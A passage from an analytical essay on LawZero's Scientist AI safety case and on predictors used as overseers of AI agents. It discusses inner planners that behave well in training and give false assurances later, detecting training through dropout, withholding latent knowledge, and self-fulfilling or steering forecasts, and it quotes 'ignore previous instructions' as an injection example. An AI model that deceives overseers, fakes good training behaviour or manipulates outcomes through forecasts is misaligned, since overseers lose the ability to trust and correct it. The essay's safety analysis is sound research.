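Suppose, for illustration, that one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, so R_shell is 10⁻⁹. If training makes dangerous Predictors at most a thousand times more common within a band (C_bad = 10³), the bound is 10³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, or one training run in a million. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

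A finite C_bad will nearly always exist, so the argument depends on whether it is much smaller than 1/R_shell. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. A network with random settings almost never predicts well, so researchers can't estimate the dangerous fraction in the low-loss bands by drawing random networks and inspecting them.

| Part of the argument | Status |
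|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence invariant | Proved within the paper's mathematical model |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| False confidence becomes rare | Proved, if training gets close to the posterior |
| Training gets close to the posterior | Assumed |
| Plain statements come to mean what they appear to mean | Assumed, with tests proposed |
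| R_shell is small | Argued informally, with a partial mathematical model |
| C_bad is small | Argued from consequence invariance |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment | Assumed, and needs checking for each use |

The last assumption is easy to overlook. A guardrail evaluates answers one at a time, and many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of disaster by 0.001, and the increases add, the odds of disaster rise by a factor of about 2.7. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget shared across all its answers.

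The paper also gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would approach the posterior, and its guarded deployment would become as safe as the posterior's. This result does not depend on C_bad or R_shell, but it does not cover a Predictor trained for a realistic length of time.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety case, describes the central result as an argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. That description is fair only if the conditions include both numbers being small, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

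### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument that R_shell is small starts from the premise that the harms that concern Bengio and colleagues need many mistakes to fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies for each user, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

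The paper calls this a heuristic, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, however, the number can be very different, because one mistaken belief could produce all 10,000 mistakes. For example, a Predictor that underestimated how much constant flattery harms vulnerable people would wrongly approve flattering replies to everyone. If 1% of the Predictors in some band had that belief and were dangerous because of it, R_shell would be at least 0.01, and the bound would be vacuous once C_bad reached 100. Neural networks are useful because they generalise from one case to similar ones, but they generalise their errors too.

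An appendix to the safety case makes the argument more carefully, using geometry. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, only a few of which matter for the harm. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter. If the arrow points in a random direction, on average 1% of its squared length lies in those 100 dimensions. By the appendix's formula, the chance that at least 5% lies there is below 10⁻⁸⁹.

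This advantage is impressive if the errors point in random directions, but Bengio and colleagues concede that it can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes. Errors on questions about harm could easily be like this, since those questions are a small part of what a general Predictor has to answer. The safety case therefore requires that they make up a minimum share of the training questions, so that wrong answers to them noticeably raise the loss. This should help with harms that developers think to ask about.

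Researchers could test the claim by training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim, but finding none would only weakly support it, since dangerous Predictors may be hard to recognise.

The flattery case is the main reason to doubt the bound. It doesn't require any hidden planning, only an ordinary mistake that applies widely.

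### A planner inside the network

AI safety researchers also worry about inner optimisers, which are processes within a trained network that search for ways to achieve a goal other than the one the developers trained it for. A Predictor containing one might answer well throughout training and then give false assurances about a few important commands.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies whether the false assurances come from a hidden planner or from ordinary error. In either case, the Predictor must make a coordinated pattern of mistakes to cause the harm, and R_shell already counts every Predictor that does so. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward the pattern. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan that spans many answers.

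Bengio and colleagues had made a related argument in 2025 about theories in the posterior itself that have hidden agendas. A theory that includes an agent with goals takes longer to describe, and each extra bit of description halves its prior weight. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable, and they expected a real agent to need many more. They also said this threat needed more research.

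Turning the Predictor into an agent may take fewer extra bits than it seems. To predict what human schemers and AI agents will do, a good Predictor must already represent how they plan. Planning is the part of an agent that takes the most bits to specify, so the only thing missing would be something that connected it to the Predictor's own answers. Nobody knows how many bits that connection would take. If it took ten, the penalty would be a factor of about a thousand, and accidental effects of training might offset it.

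The objection has a better answer when the agent exists only as a hypothesis. If the evidence suggests a hidden schemer, an honest Predictor should assign some probability to the schemer's plans, which raises its estimates of harm and makes the guardrail more cautious. This doesn't help against an actual planner in the network that suppresses those estimates.

A planner of that sort would benefit from telling training from deployment. In an experiment published by LawZero, existing language models could recognise both dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and random noise added to their internal activity. Developers have used dropout during training and sometimes add noise during ordinary use, so a model might be able to tell that it was being trained without any clue in the text. The experiment doesn't show that models use this ability to deceive, but it makes good behaviour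 in training slightly weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment.

An independent critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, predicts that the Scientist AI will suffer the same alignment failures as agents. It also sees a philosophical difficulty in an AI predicting the world without being able to model itself. The safety case partly answers this point, because its Predictor has to predict the effects of its own answers. But this gives up some of the protection in the 2025 design, which was meant to have no built-in awareness of its own situation.

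### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

An overseer may detect more than it reports. Suppose an agent has altered a server's logs to hide a theft. The overseer's network might register small signs of tampering, yet the overseer might still answer that nothing is wrong, as a human reading the logs would. If its developers trained it on the judgements of people who would also have been fooled, they couldn't tell whether it had learned to report the truth or to report what people would think. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting a model to report the information it has "eliciting latent knowledge".

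Bengio and colleagues try to address this problem by having the Predictor reason in statements that people can read. An operator can ask directly whether somebody altered the logs, rather than what an expert would conclude from them. When the Explainer is used, its hypotheses also affect the final probability. A plausible explanation unrelated to the answer would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises.

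They concede that this solves only part of the problem. The network could hold information that it can't put into words, and this information might never appear among the hypotheses. They argue that their guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because any dangerous use of hidden knowledge would again require coordinated mistakes.

Bengio says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. He thinks this is enough for safety, because people could trust the answers it gives with high confidence.

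For an overseer, withholding information can be as bad as lying. Suppose one command in 200 is an attack. If the network detects an attack but that information doesn't reach the answer, the overseer may report only the general risk of 0.5%. This isn't a lie, but a guardrail that blocks commands above 1% risk would let the attack through. Bengio's distinction between withholding and lying works much better for a scientific assistant, whose users can investigate further when an answer is vague.

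### What the safety case leaves out

The guarantee covers one danger, which is that the Predictor itself turns out to be dangerous through hidden goals or some other coordinated pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude several others:

- **Misuse.** Somebody could ask an honest Predictor how to build a weapon and get an honest answer.
- **Honest mistakes.** The Predictor could miss a new type of attack because it had too little data or computing power.
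- **Adversarial queries.** An agent could word its request so as to produce a wrong estimate.
- **Several Predictors together.** The theorem is about one Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether safety carries over when many interact.
- **Agents built on top.** A scaffold can ask the Predictor which action would best achieve a goal and then carry it out, which makes the whole system an agent.

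They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the prior in order to make the posterior itself harmful.

These exclusions matter more for an overseer than for most other uses. An AI trying to run a forbidden command has a reason to describe it misleadingly, and a widely used overseer would run as many copies. Contextualization should give some protection. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives them as a record of what somebody wrote, not as an instruction to follow. But it would receive a false description of a command in the same way, and would still have to estimate whether the description is true.

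### What LawZero has built

The safety case reports no experiments but proposes several, including tests of contextualization, of false confidence and of how common dangerous Predictors are. There seem to be no published results from a trained Predictor, and the dropout experiment used existing language models. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had used the underlying methods to find causal theories in particular fields, but with networks much smaller than the leading AI models, and that nobody had yet shown how to scale the methods up.

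LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. If so, a laboratory could keep its chips and much of its software. It would still have to contextualize its data and train a new model, because the safety case rules out starting from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning an existing model to test whether their objective makes it safer and more accurate.

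Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics reply that the approach would be less sound in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter. Lateness is a serious problem for an overseer in particular. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so LawZero would have to match the leading laboratories with a new method and far less money. A guardrail fine-tuned from an existing language model could be ready much sooner, but it would start from a model that has already learned to imitate people, and the safety case wouldn't apply to it.

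## How a predictor could still steer the world

Even if LawZero's Predictor answers every question honestly, people will act on its answers, and their actions will affect what happens. A prediction that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called performative, and an overseer would make such predictions constantly. For example, if it warns that an agent is about to steal data and the company switches the agent off, the theft never happens.

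*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists performativity as a basic problem with AI oracles, and suggests that even an AI with no awareness of its situation could produce a self-fulfilling prophecy. The problem therefore doesn't require an AI with goals. But it gets worse if developers reward an AI when its forecasts come true, because this also rewards making events easier to forecast.

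### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance of a run on a bank. After a low forecast, few customers withdraw their money and the chance of a run is 10%. After a high one, customers panic and the chance is 99%. The AI could forecast either 10% or 99% and be right. Each is a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it.

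The two forecasts don't score equally well. Log loss, the penalty that developers use to train most language models, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The expected loss is

- at 10%: −(0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9) ≈ 0.33
- at 99%: −(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.06

An AI that chose its forecast to minimise this loss would publish 99% and cause the run, because a nearly certain event is easier to forecast than an uncertain one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so a powerful system that favoured predictable worlds could be extremely dangerous.

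Rewarding accuracy can also make forecasts less accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose customers react more smoothly. If the published forecast is *p*, the chance of a run becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). The forecast matches the resulting chance only at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and none of these has the lowest expected log loss. A predictor that minimizes log loss would therefore publish a forecast that doesn't match the chance it produces.

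| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The best forecast for the AI's score is about 97%, which both causes the run and exaggerates its likelihood.

When forecasts don't affect events, a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, gives the best expected score only to an honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule can fail when forecasts do affect events, even if there is only one fixed point. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the typical error was equivalent to moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. For questions with two outcomes, special rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But these rules penalize the same error vastly more at some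 probabilities than at others, which would make them poorly suited to training an AI. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, whose accuracy is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose software hides one answer in a hundred, chosen at random, and scores it once the outcome is known. For the other ninety-nine, people give the oracle a score of zero and switch it off before they read the answer. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, so its best answer is the probability of a bank run if nobody sees the forecast.

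One test of this method used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for read ones. The method removes the reward for manipulation, but its forecasts describe only what would happen if no one read them.

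An overseer that warns of a theft should say how likely the theft is if nobody heeds the warning. This is often what people want to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to make the predictions false.

Such warnings are hard to score because people can learn whether a hidden warning was right only by leaving it unread and letting the agent carry on. An overseer trained this way would be out of action in a random 1% of cases, which is tolerable when company profits are at stake but not when the danger is an engineered pandemic. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by hiding the answer only inside the system's model of the world. The accuracy of the warnings then depends on how well that model describes a situation that may never occur.

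Hiding a forecast may also fail if other copies of the AI make the same one. If ten newspapers use the same AI and software hides one newspaper's forecast, the other nine still publish theirs, so customers may panic anyway. For a similar reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer. This rule would be very hard to follow with many copies of an overseer running and other companies building their own.

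They also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers and so cannot write a persuasive message. A predictor that gives a guardrail only a probability is already close to this. The restriction is a good defence against persuasion, but a single number can still influence events. For example, publishing a high probability that a bank will fail could cause a run on that bank.

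### Myopia and old data

A myopic predictor's objective covers only the present question. If it also covered later questions, the predictor might give a poor forecast today to make tomorrow's events easier to predict, or to lead people to ask easier questions. It might also give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Myopia removes the incentive to do either, but it doesn't prevent the bank run, because the forecast, the panic it causes and the score all belong to one question.

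Training an AI on fixed past data can't reward it for causing bank runs, because a forecast made today can't change last year's bank records. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider what happens when developers repeatedly publish forecasts, record the outcomes and retrain the AI to match them, treating the outcomes as fixed each time. In their bank example, if the first forecast is a 30% chance of a run, runs happen 25% of the time. The next forecast is then 25%, the following one is about 20%, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the next two are 72% and 74%, and the forecasts eventually reach 90%.

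Both series end in honest forecasts, and the training doesn't favour bank runs at any step. But whether the bank is likely to fail depends on the first forecast, which may be an accident. A predictor with no preference about the bank can therefore still do it great harm.

Fixed data also doesn't determine what an AI will do once its forecasts begin to affect outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues explain that the data contains no case in which the AI's own forecast changed the outcome, or should have changed it but didn't. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly whether or not it later took its own influence into account. Its training data would also include plenty of text by people who consider their own influence, such as central bankers worrying about how markets will react to their forecasts.

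*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways steering could arise without anyone training for it. A network might have learned to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies could also select for steering. If customers keep whichever forecaster has been right most often, they will tend to keep forecasters that cause what they forecast, even if each one learned only from old records. LawZero's consequence invariance rule covers this kind of selection by developers, but it can't stop customers from doing it.

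### Asking about every possible answer

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, but one that takes it into account may choose answers that come true because it gave them. LawZero addresses this by having the Predictor estimate what would follow from each possible answer, without choosing among them. For the bank, the question becomes "If the system published *q*, how likely would a run be?", for many values of *q*.

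The question treats the published answer as an intervention, as if somebody had set it from outside. A forecast of 99% would normally suggest that the forecaster had seen something alarming in the bank's accounts. But a number set from outside is no evidence about the accounts, so only its effects on customers count. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to learn this distinction.

A forecast *q* is self-consistent if

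*q* = Q(run | context, do(published answer = *q*)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. In the first bank example, both 10% and 99% pass. The scaffold then chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. That rule would select 10%. The guardrail would also stop the other forecast. If the chance of a run is 10% when nobody publishes anything, publishing 99% raises the log-odds by about 6.8, far above a limit of, say, 0.1.

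This is the most convincing fix so far because it doesn't require the Predictor to ignore its own influence. But somebody still has to write the rule for choosing a forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the rule could ignore consequences, for example by picking the least definite forecast. In the smoother bank example, that would be 60%, which is much worse for the bank than 10%. Choosing by predicted harm is better, but then the whole system steers events towards a goal, although at least people chose that goal and can read it in the code.

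Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, and guardrails can easily produce such cases. Suppose a command has a 30% chance of destroying a database, and software blocks any command with a forecast risk of 1% or more. If the overseer forecasts 30%, the software blocks the command and the risk falls to zero. If the overseer forecasts 0.5%, the command runs and the risk is 30%. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose the forecast with the smallest mismatch, which here is 1%. The software would block the command, but anyone reading the log would think the command had posed little risk.

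A better question is how likely the command is to destroy the database if it runs. The answer is 30% whether or not the software blocks the command. LawZero's guardrail relies on questions like this because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it.

The main weakness is that these "what if" answers are hard to check. People see what happens after the forecast they published, but not what would have happened if they had published a different one. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest building toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how much a network would learn from these toy situations about real bank customers, or about agents trying to evade an overseer.

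### Misleading people about the option they reject

Forecasts that depend on what people do can give a forecaster a new way to steer them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a forecaster that predicts what would follow from each possible action and is scored after people act and see the outcome. If the score depends only on the forecast for the action they took, the forecaster can lie about the others without penalty.

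Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that applies easily to an overseer. Suppose a company asks an AI to compare two plans for containing a rogue agent. Plan A has a 50% chance of working and plan B has a 25% chance. If the AI reports this honestly, the company chooses A, and the AI's expected log loss is 0.69. If the AI says that A has only a 20% chance, the company chooses B, and nobody finds out how well A would have worked. The AI's expected loss falls to 0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

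Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the company always takes the plan with the best forecast and the rule treats all outcomes alike. A rule that treated outcomes differently would have to specify which ones the company wants, and the difficulty of writing down what people want is a large part of why AI is hard to control.

Hudson avoids the problem by using two forecasters and scoring each on its accuracy minus the other's. An easily predicted plan is easy for both, so neither gains by steering the company towards it. If both understated how well plan A would do, either could improve its score by forecasting it accurately. Hudson proves that the company then chooses its best option if both forecasters have the same information.

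Hudson's experiments simulated a decision with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let training account for how each forecast changed the decision. With ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all the actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved, and so did the decisions. Hudson then tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Competition between two differing forecasts removed it faster and more completely than the equivalent of training on historical data alone.

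These results are encouraging, but Hudson built the incentive to steer into the experiment. They suggest how developers might remove steering, but offer little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it. LawZero also couldn't adopt the method unchanged, because it scores forecasts by what happens after people act on them, which LawZero forbids in training.

### Does a good enough predictor become a planner?

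Some AI safety researchers think that a sufficiently general predictor will end up using its influence even if its developers train it only on old data. They argue that to make a forecast, a network has to choose which inputs to attend to, which calculations to do and when to stop, and that training shapes all of these choices to improve accuracy. A network that models the world well will also model how its answers affect the world. Influencing people or taking over more computers to calculate with would be further ways to improve accuracy, so the network would naturally use them too. On this view, a very general predictor is a consequentialist, a system that does whatever it expects will achieve its objective. Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument when he claimed that a question-answering machine must plan what to learn.

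The usual reply is that training works against such steering. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments to a network, each of which reduces the loss on recorded cases. Suppose the true chance of a run is 10%, but part of the network pushes the forecast up to 20% because this would make later questions easier. The expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.36. Because the records are fixed, the higher forecast can't make later questions easier, so the adjustments weaken that part of the network.

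Defenders of the argument answer that a clever planner would forecast honestly during training and begin to steer only after deployment. Its training loss would be the same as an honest predictor's, but so would that of a network that forecasts well in training and then displays only pictures of paperclips. The fact that a network would fit the training data is therefore little reason to expect training to produce it. Training would also have to pass through clumsier planners, which would sometimes mistake training for deployment and lose accuracy. LawZero's dropout experiment weakens this last point, because it showed that existing models can detect some signs of training.

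The reply is strong against any planner that gives up accuracy now for a later benefit, but much weaker against the bank run, because a forecast of 99% gives up no accuracy. Training on fixed data neither rewards nor penalizes that choice, so the outcome depends on how the network behaves in a situation that training did not cover.

The argument for planning does not hold for all predictors, because choosing which calculation to do next is different from choosing what should happen in the world. Route-finding software, for example, chooses which roads to examine first, but this does not lead it to change the traffic on them. The argument is much stronger for an overseer that reasons at length, uses tools, and whose developers reward it when its forecasts come true. Such an overseer already chooses actions as well as calculations, and its training rewards the effects of those actions. LawZero's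 Predictor is more like the route-finding software, but the overseers that are easiest for companies to build may be more like the second kind of system.

### Predicting what another AI would write

A predictor could also do harm by accurately imitating someone harmful. Hubinger and colleagues consider a language model that predicts what text would appear in a given situation. If people ask it for a brilliant research paper from the future, its prediction depends on who probably wrote the paper. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong chess game were almost certainly human, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a computer. The same may become true of research. If the likeliest author is a powerful AI that wants to manipulate its readers, a good prediction of the paper will contain the manipulation.

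Models were already attributing text to AIs several years ago. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 continue an article called "The future of AI", and the model ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." The model's developers had trained it further after it learned to predict text, and that training might also explain the line.

The danger grows with the difficulty of the request. Suppose the model estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden, hostile superintelligence exists and would fake whatever people ask to see, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish a complete solution to AI safety next year. If somebody asks for that solution, the model's estimates make the hostile AI about ten times as likely as people to have written it. If somebody asks for a modest paper that people would publish half the time, the chance that the AI wrote it is only about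 1 in 500. This can happen even if the model has no goals and isn't superintelligent, since even a rough imitation of a hostile superintelligence could contain dangerous advice.

Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies. People could prompt the model with a scenario in which a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, making new AIs unlikely. But a superintelligence that already existed could have faked the evidence of the disaster, so the 1 in 1,000 chance remains. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but they would probably miss some, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write things for it. The safest remedy is to ask only for work that people could plausibly have done, but this gives up much of the benefit of a superhuman predictor.

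LawZero's design avoids much of this because its Predictor judges statements instead of continuing documents. If people ask whether a containment plan would work, the Predictor should give a lower probability to account for the possibility that a hostile AI wrote the plan. But the scaffold could reintroduce imitation. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would contain enough information to recover ordinary next-word prediction. Code could query it for the probability of each possible next word, pick one, and repeat until it had written a document in a hostile AI's style.

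For a public version of the Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues would forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. An overseer can't follow that rule, because its job is to predict what other AIs will do. If it accurately predicts the text of a manipulative message, that text could persuade operators about as well as the original. The overseer can reduce this risk by estimating the probability that an agent's next message will cause harm, without producing the message, but operators investigating an attack may want to see the message too.

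## How much freedom to act an overseer needs

An overseer that only displays a number has almost no freedom to act, while one that hunts a rogue AI through other people's computers has a great deal. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have done every job in the table below. The more of a job the overseer has to do unaided, the less likely a predictor without goals is to be able to do it.

| Job | What the overseer must do unaided | Is a predictor enough? |
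|---|---|---|
| Report to a person | Estimate the risk and display it | Yes |
| Veto a proposed action | Estimate the risk and apply a fixed rule | Yes, with code for the rule |
| Interrupt a running system | Keep watching, and stop the system safely | Yes, if people have planned how to stop it |
| Investigate unknown systems | Choose what to examine next | Only if people or code do the choosing |
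| Pursue a rogue AI across networks | Break into computers, adapt and fight back | No |

### Reporting to a person

Suppose an AI agent at a bank proposes a payment. An overseer estimates a 4% chance that the payment is fraudulent and shows this estimate to an employee, who decides what to do. The overseer needs no preference about the payment and no power over it, so a predictor is enough.

A company whose agents take a million actions a day has about twelve to review every second, far more than people can read. The company also has to decide whether an agent should wait for the reviewer's answer before continuing. If a review takes ten minutes, waiting delays the agent by that long each time, but an agent that issues one command a second without waiting will issue 600 more before the reviewer replies. Waiting makes sense before steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money or deleting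 the only backup. A late report does little harm when people can easily reverse the step.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the guardrail could pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. This saves labour, but somebody has to decide how risky a case must be before a person reviews it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets this threshold for AI-written answers by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it would prevent. If an answer has a 30% chance of containing a fault, a review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss the fault would cause, but not if it costs 40%.

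### When to block an action

The same comparison tells an overseer with a veto when to use it. Let *p* be the probability that an action causes harm, *L* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of blocking, which includes delay and lost work. Allowing the action costs *p* × *L* on average, and blocking it costs *C*, so blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose blocking a command costs $50 of an engineer's time. If the command might destroy a database worth $100,000, the code should block it if the risk exceeds 0.05%. If the command might lose a report worth $500, the code should block it only if the risk exceeds 10%. A 1% limit for every action would be twenty times too high for the database and ten times too low for the report.

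Weather forecasters have long used this rule. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies it to icy roads and gives *C*/*L* as the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast, meaning that, for example, ice forms on 10% of the occasions when the forecast is 10%. The rule can fail if calibration is poor. An overseer that reported 0.02% for commands whose true risk was 0.2% would let the database command through.

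The rule also assumes that a block prevents the damage. If agents found another way to do the same damage after half of all blocks, each block would prevent only half the expected loss, and the threshold for blocking would double. An overseer that agents can easily bypass should therefore block less often, which is a good reason to fix the workarounds first.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, notes that the ratio *C*/*L* can vary a lot between users of the same forecast. A hospital and a game studio could likewise buy the same predictor and set very different limits. A designer can also attach several responses to one estimate. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) covers warnings where the user takes a further protective action at each threshold the forecast passes. In an overseer, the predictor would still supply only a probability,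 and the code might record an action at 0.01%, ask a person about it at 0.1%, block it at 1% and suspend the agent at 10%.

### LawZero's version of the rule

LawZero's guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it. For a harmful event *H*, the code withholds the answer when

(log-odds of *H* if released) − (log-odds of *H* if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a limit that people choose. Because of the comparison, the guardrail doesn't block harmless answers merely because the world is dangerous. If a bank has a 20% chance of failing whatever the system does, an answer about gardening leaves both figures at 20% and passes.

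Log-odds can give different results from the cost rule. Suppose α is 0.1. An answer that raises the chance of a harm from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by 0.69, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 20% to 21.5% raises the log-odds by only 0.09, so it passes, although it adds 15,000 times as much risk. If blocking an answer were a thousandth as bad as the harm, the cost rule would let the first answer through and block the second. LawZero's rule is sensitive to answers that multiply a tiny risk, which is useful for catastrophes whose damage nobody can quantify, but it is a poor guide when the harm is already fairly likely.

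Bengio and colleagues also set a minimum for the probabilities, because the log-odds of zero are infinite. The choice of minimum affects safety too, because with a minimum of one in 10,000, the code would treat one in a million and two in a million as the same number and let the answer through.

Designers can build caution into the estimate as well as the limit. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagined a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. An average of their estimates can drown out a correct minority, while always trusting the most alarmed member would block far too much. So they multiply each theory's plausibility by the chance of harm it implies, find the theory with the highest product, and use that theory's chance of harm. An invented example shows the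 effect:

| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is about 2.8%, but theory B has the highest product, so the cautious estimate is 20%. With a limit of 5%, the action would run under the average but not under the cautious estimate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. They don't work out how much data is enough, and the proof requires the correct theory to be among those the system considers. Using the cautious estimate also causes more false alarms.

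### Who sets the limit

A predictor can't discover the right values of *C*, *L* and α by studying the world, because those values depend on what people care about. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) describes the same difficulty in government. A policy's costs may be financial, political, social or psychological. They often can't be observed, and they may differ between the policymaker and the public.

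Suppose a leak of customer records would cost a company $5,000 and its customers $95,000, and blocking an action costs the company $50. If the company counts only its own losses, it will block actions with a leak risk above 1%. If it also counts its customers' losses, it should block actions with a risk above 0.05%. An action with a 0.5% risk would be allowed in the first case but blocked in the second, even though the risk estimate is the same and undistorted in both.

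The definition of harm also depends on values. Bengio and colleagues leave it to designers, who describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and give the example of a single actor gaining economic, computational or political resources beyond some limit. Where to set that limit is a political question, and governments would probably want a higher one for themselves than for their rivals.

Ordinary language is ambiguous, so the 2025 design has the guardrail consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the chance that an action breaks at least one of them. The strictest plausible interpretation therefore strongly influences the estimate. For instance, a rule against exposing personal data might stop a shop's agent from giving a customer's address to a courier.

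Bengio and colleagues concede that choosing the right harmful event is very difficult, and add that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail, not the Predictor's training. That is a fair answer to the worry that the Predictor would learn to exploit gaps in the definition, but the AIs an overseer watches may well look for those gaps.

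If the predictor has no preferences, the overseer's decisions therefore depend on the preferences of whoever sets the rule. This is an improvement where other people can see the rule and object to it. It also gives power to whoever sets the rule, because anyone who controlled the limit in a widely used overseer's rule could quietly stop other people's agents, or let their own through, by changing one number.

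### False alarms and accumulated risk

Even an accurate overseer will raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The overseer detects 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. At three minutes each, checking them all would take about 50 hours of work a day. Half of them would be real if the overseer wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 100,000.

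The overseer can still be useful if the harms it prevents are large enough. If a block costs $50 and a harm costs $100,000, blocking all 1,010 flagged actions costs about $50,500 a day and prevents about $990,000 of damage. If each harm costs only $1,000, the same blocks prevent $9,900 of damage, about a fifth of what they cost. Code can keep applying the rule all day, but people who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false will probably stop reading them, as many users of Claude Code seem to have done with its permission prompts. When false alarms are this common, automatic blocking may be safer than asking a person each time, as long as people can appeal blocks and regularly check a sample of them.

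The risks of the actions that pass also add up. If 10,000 actions each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

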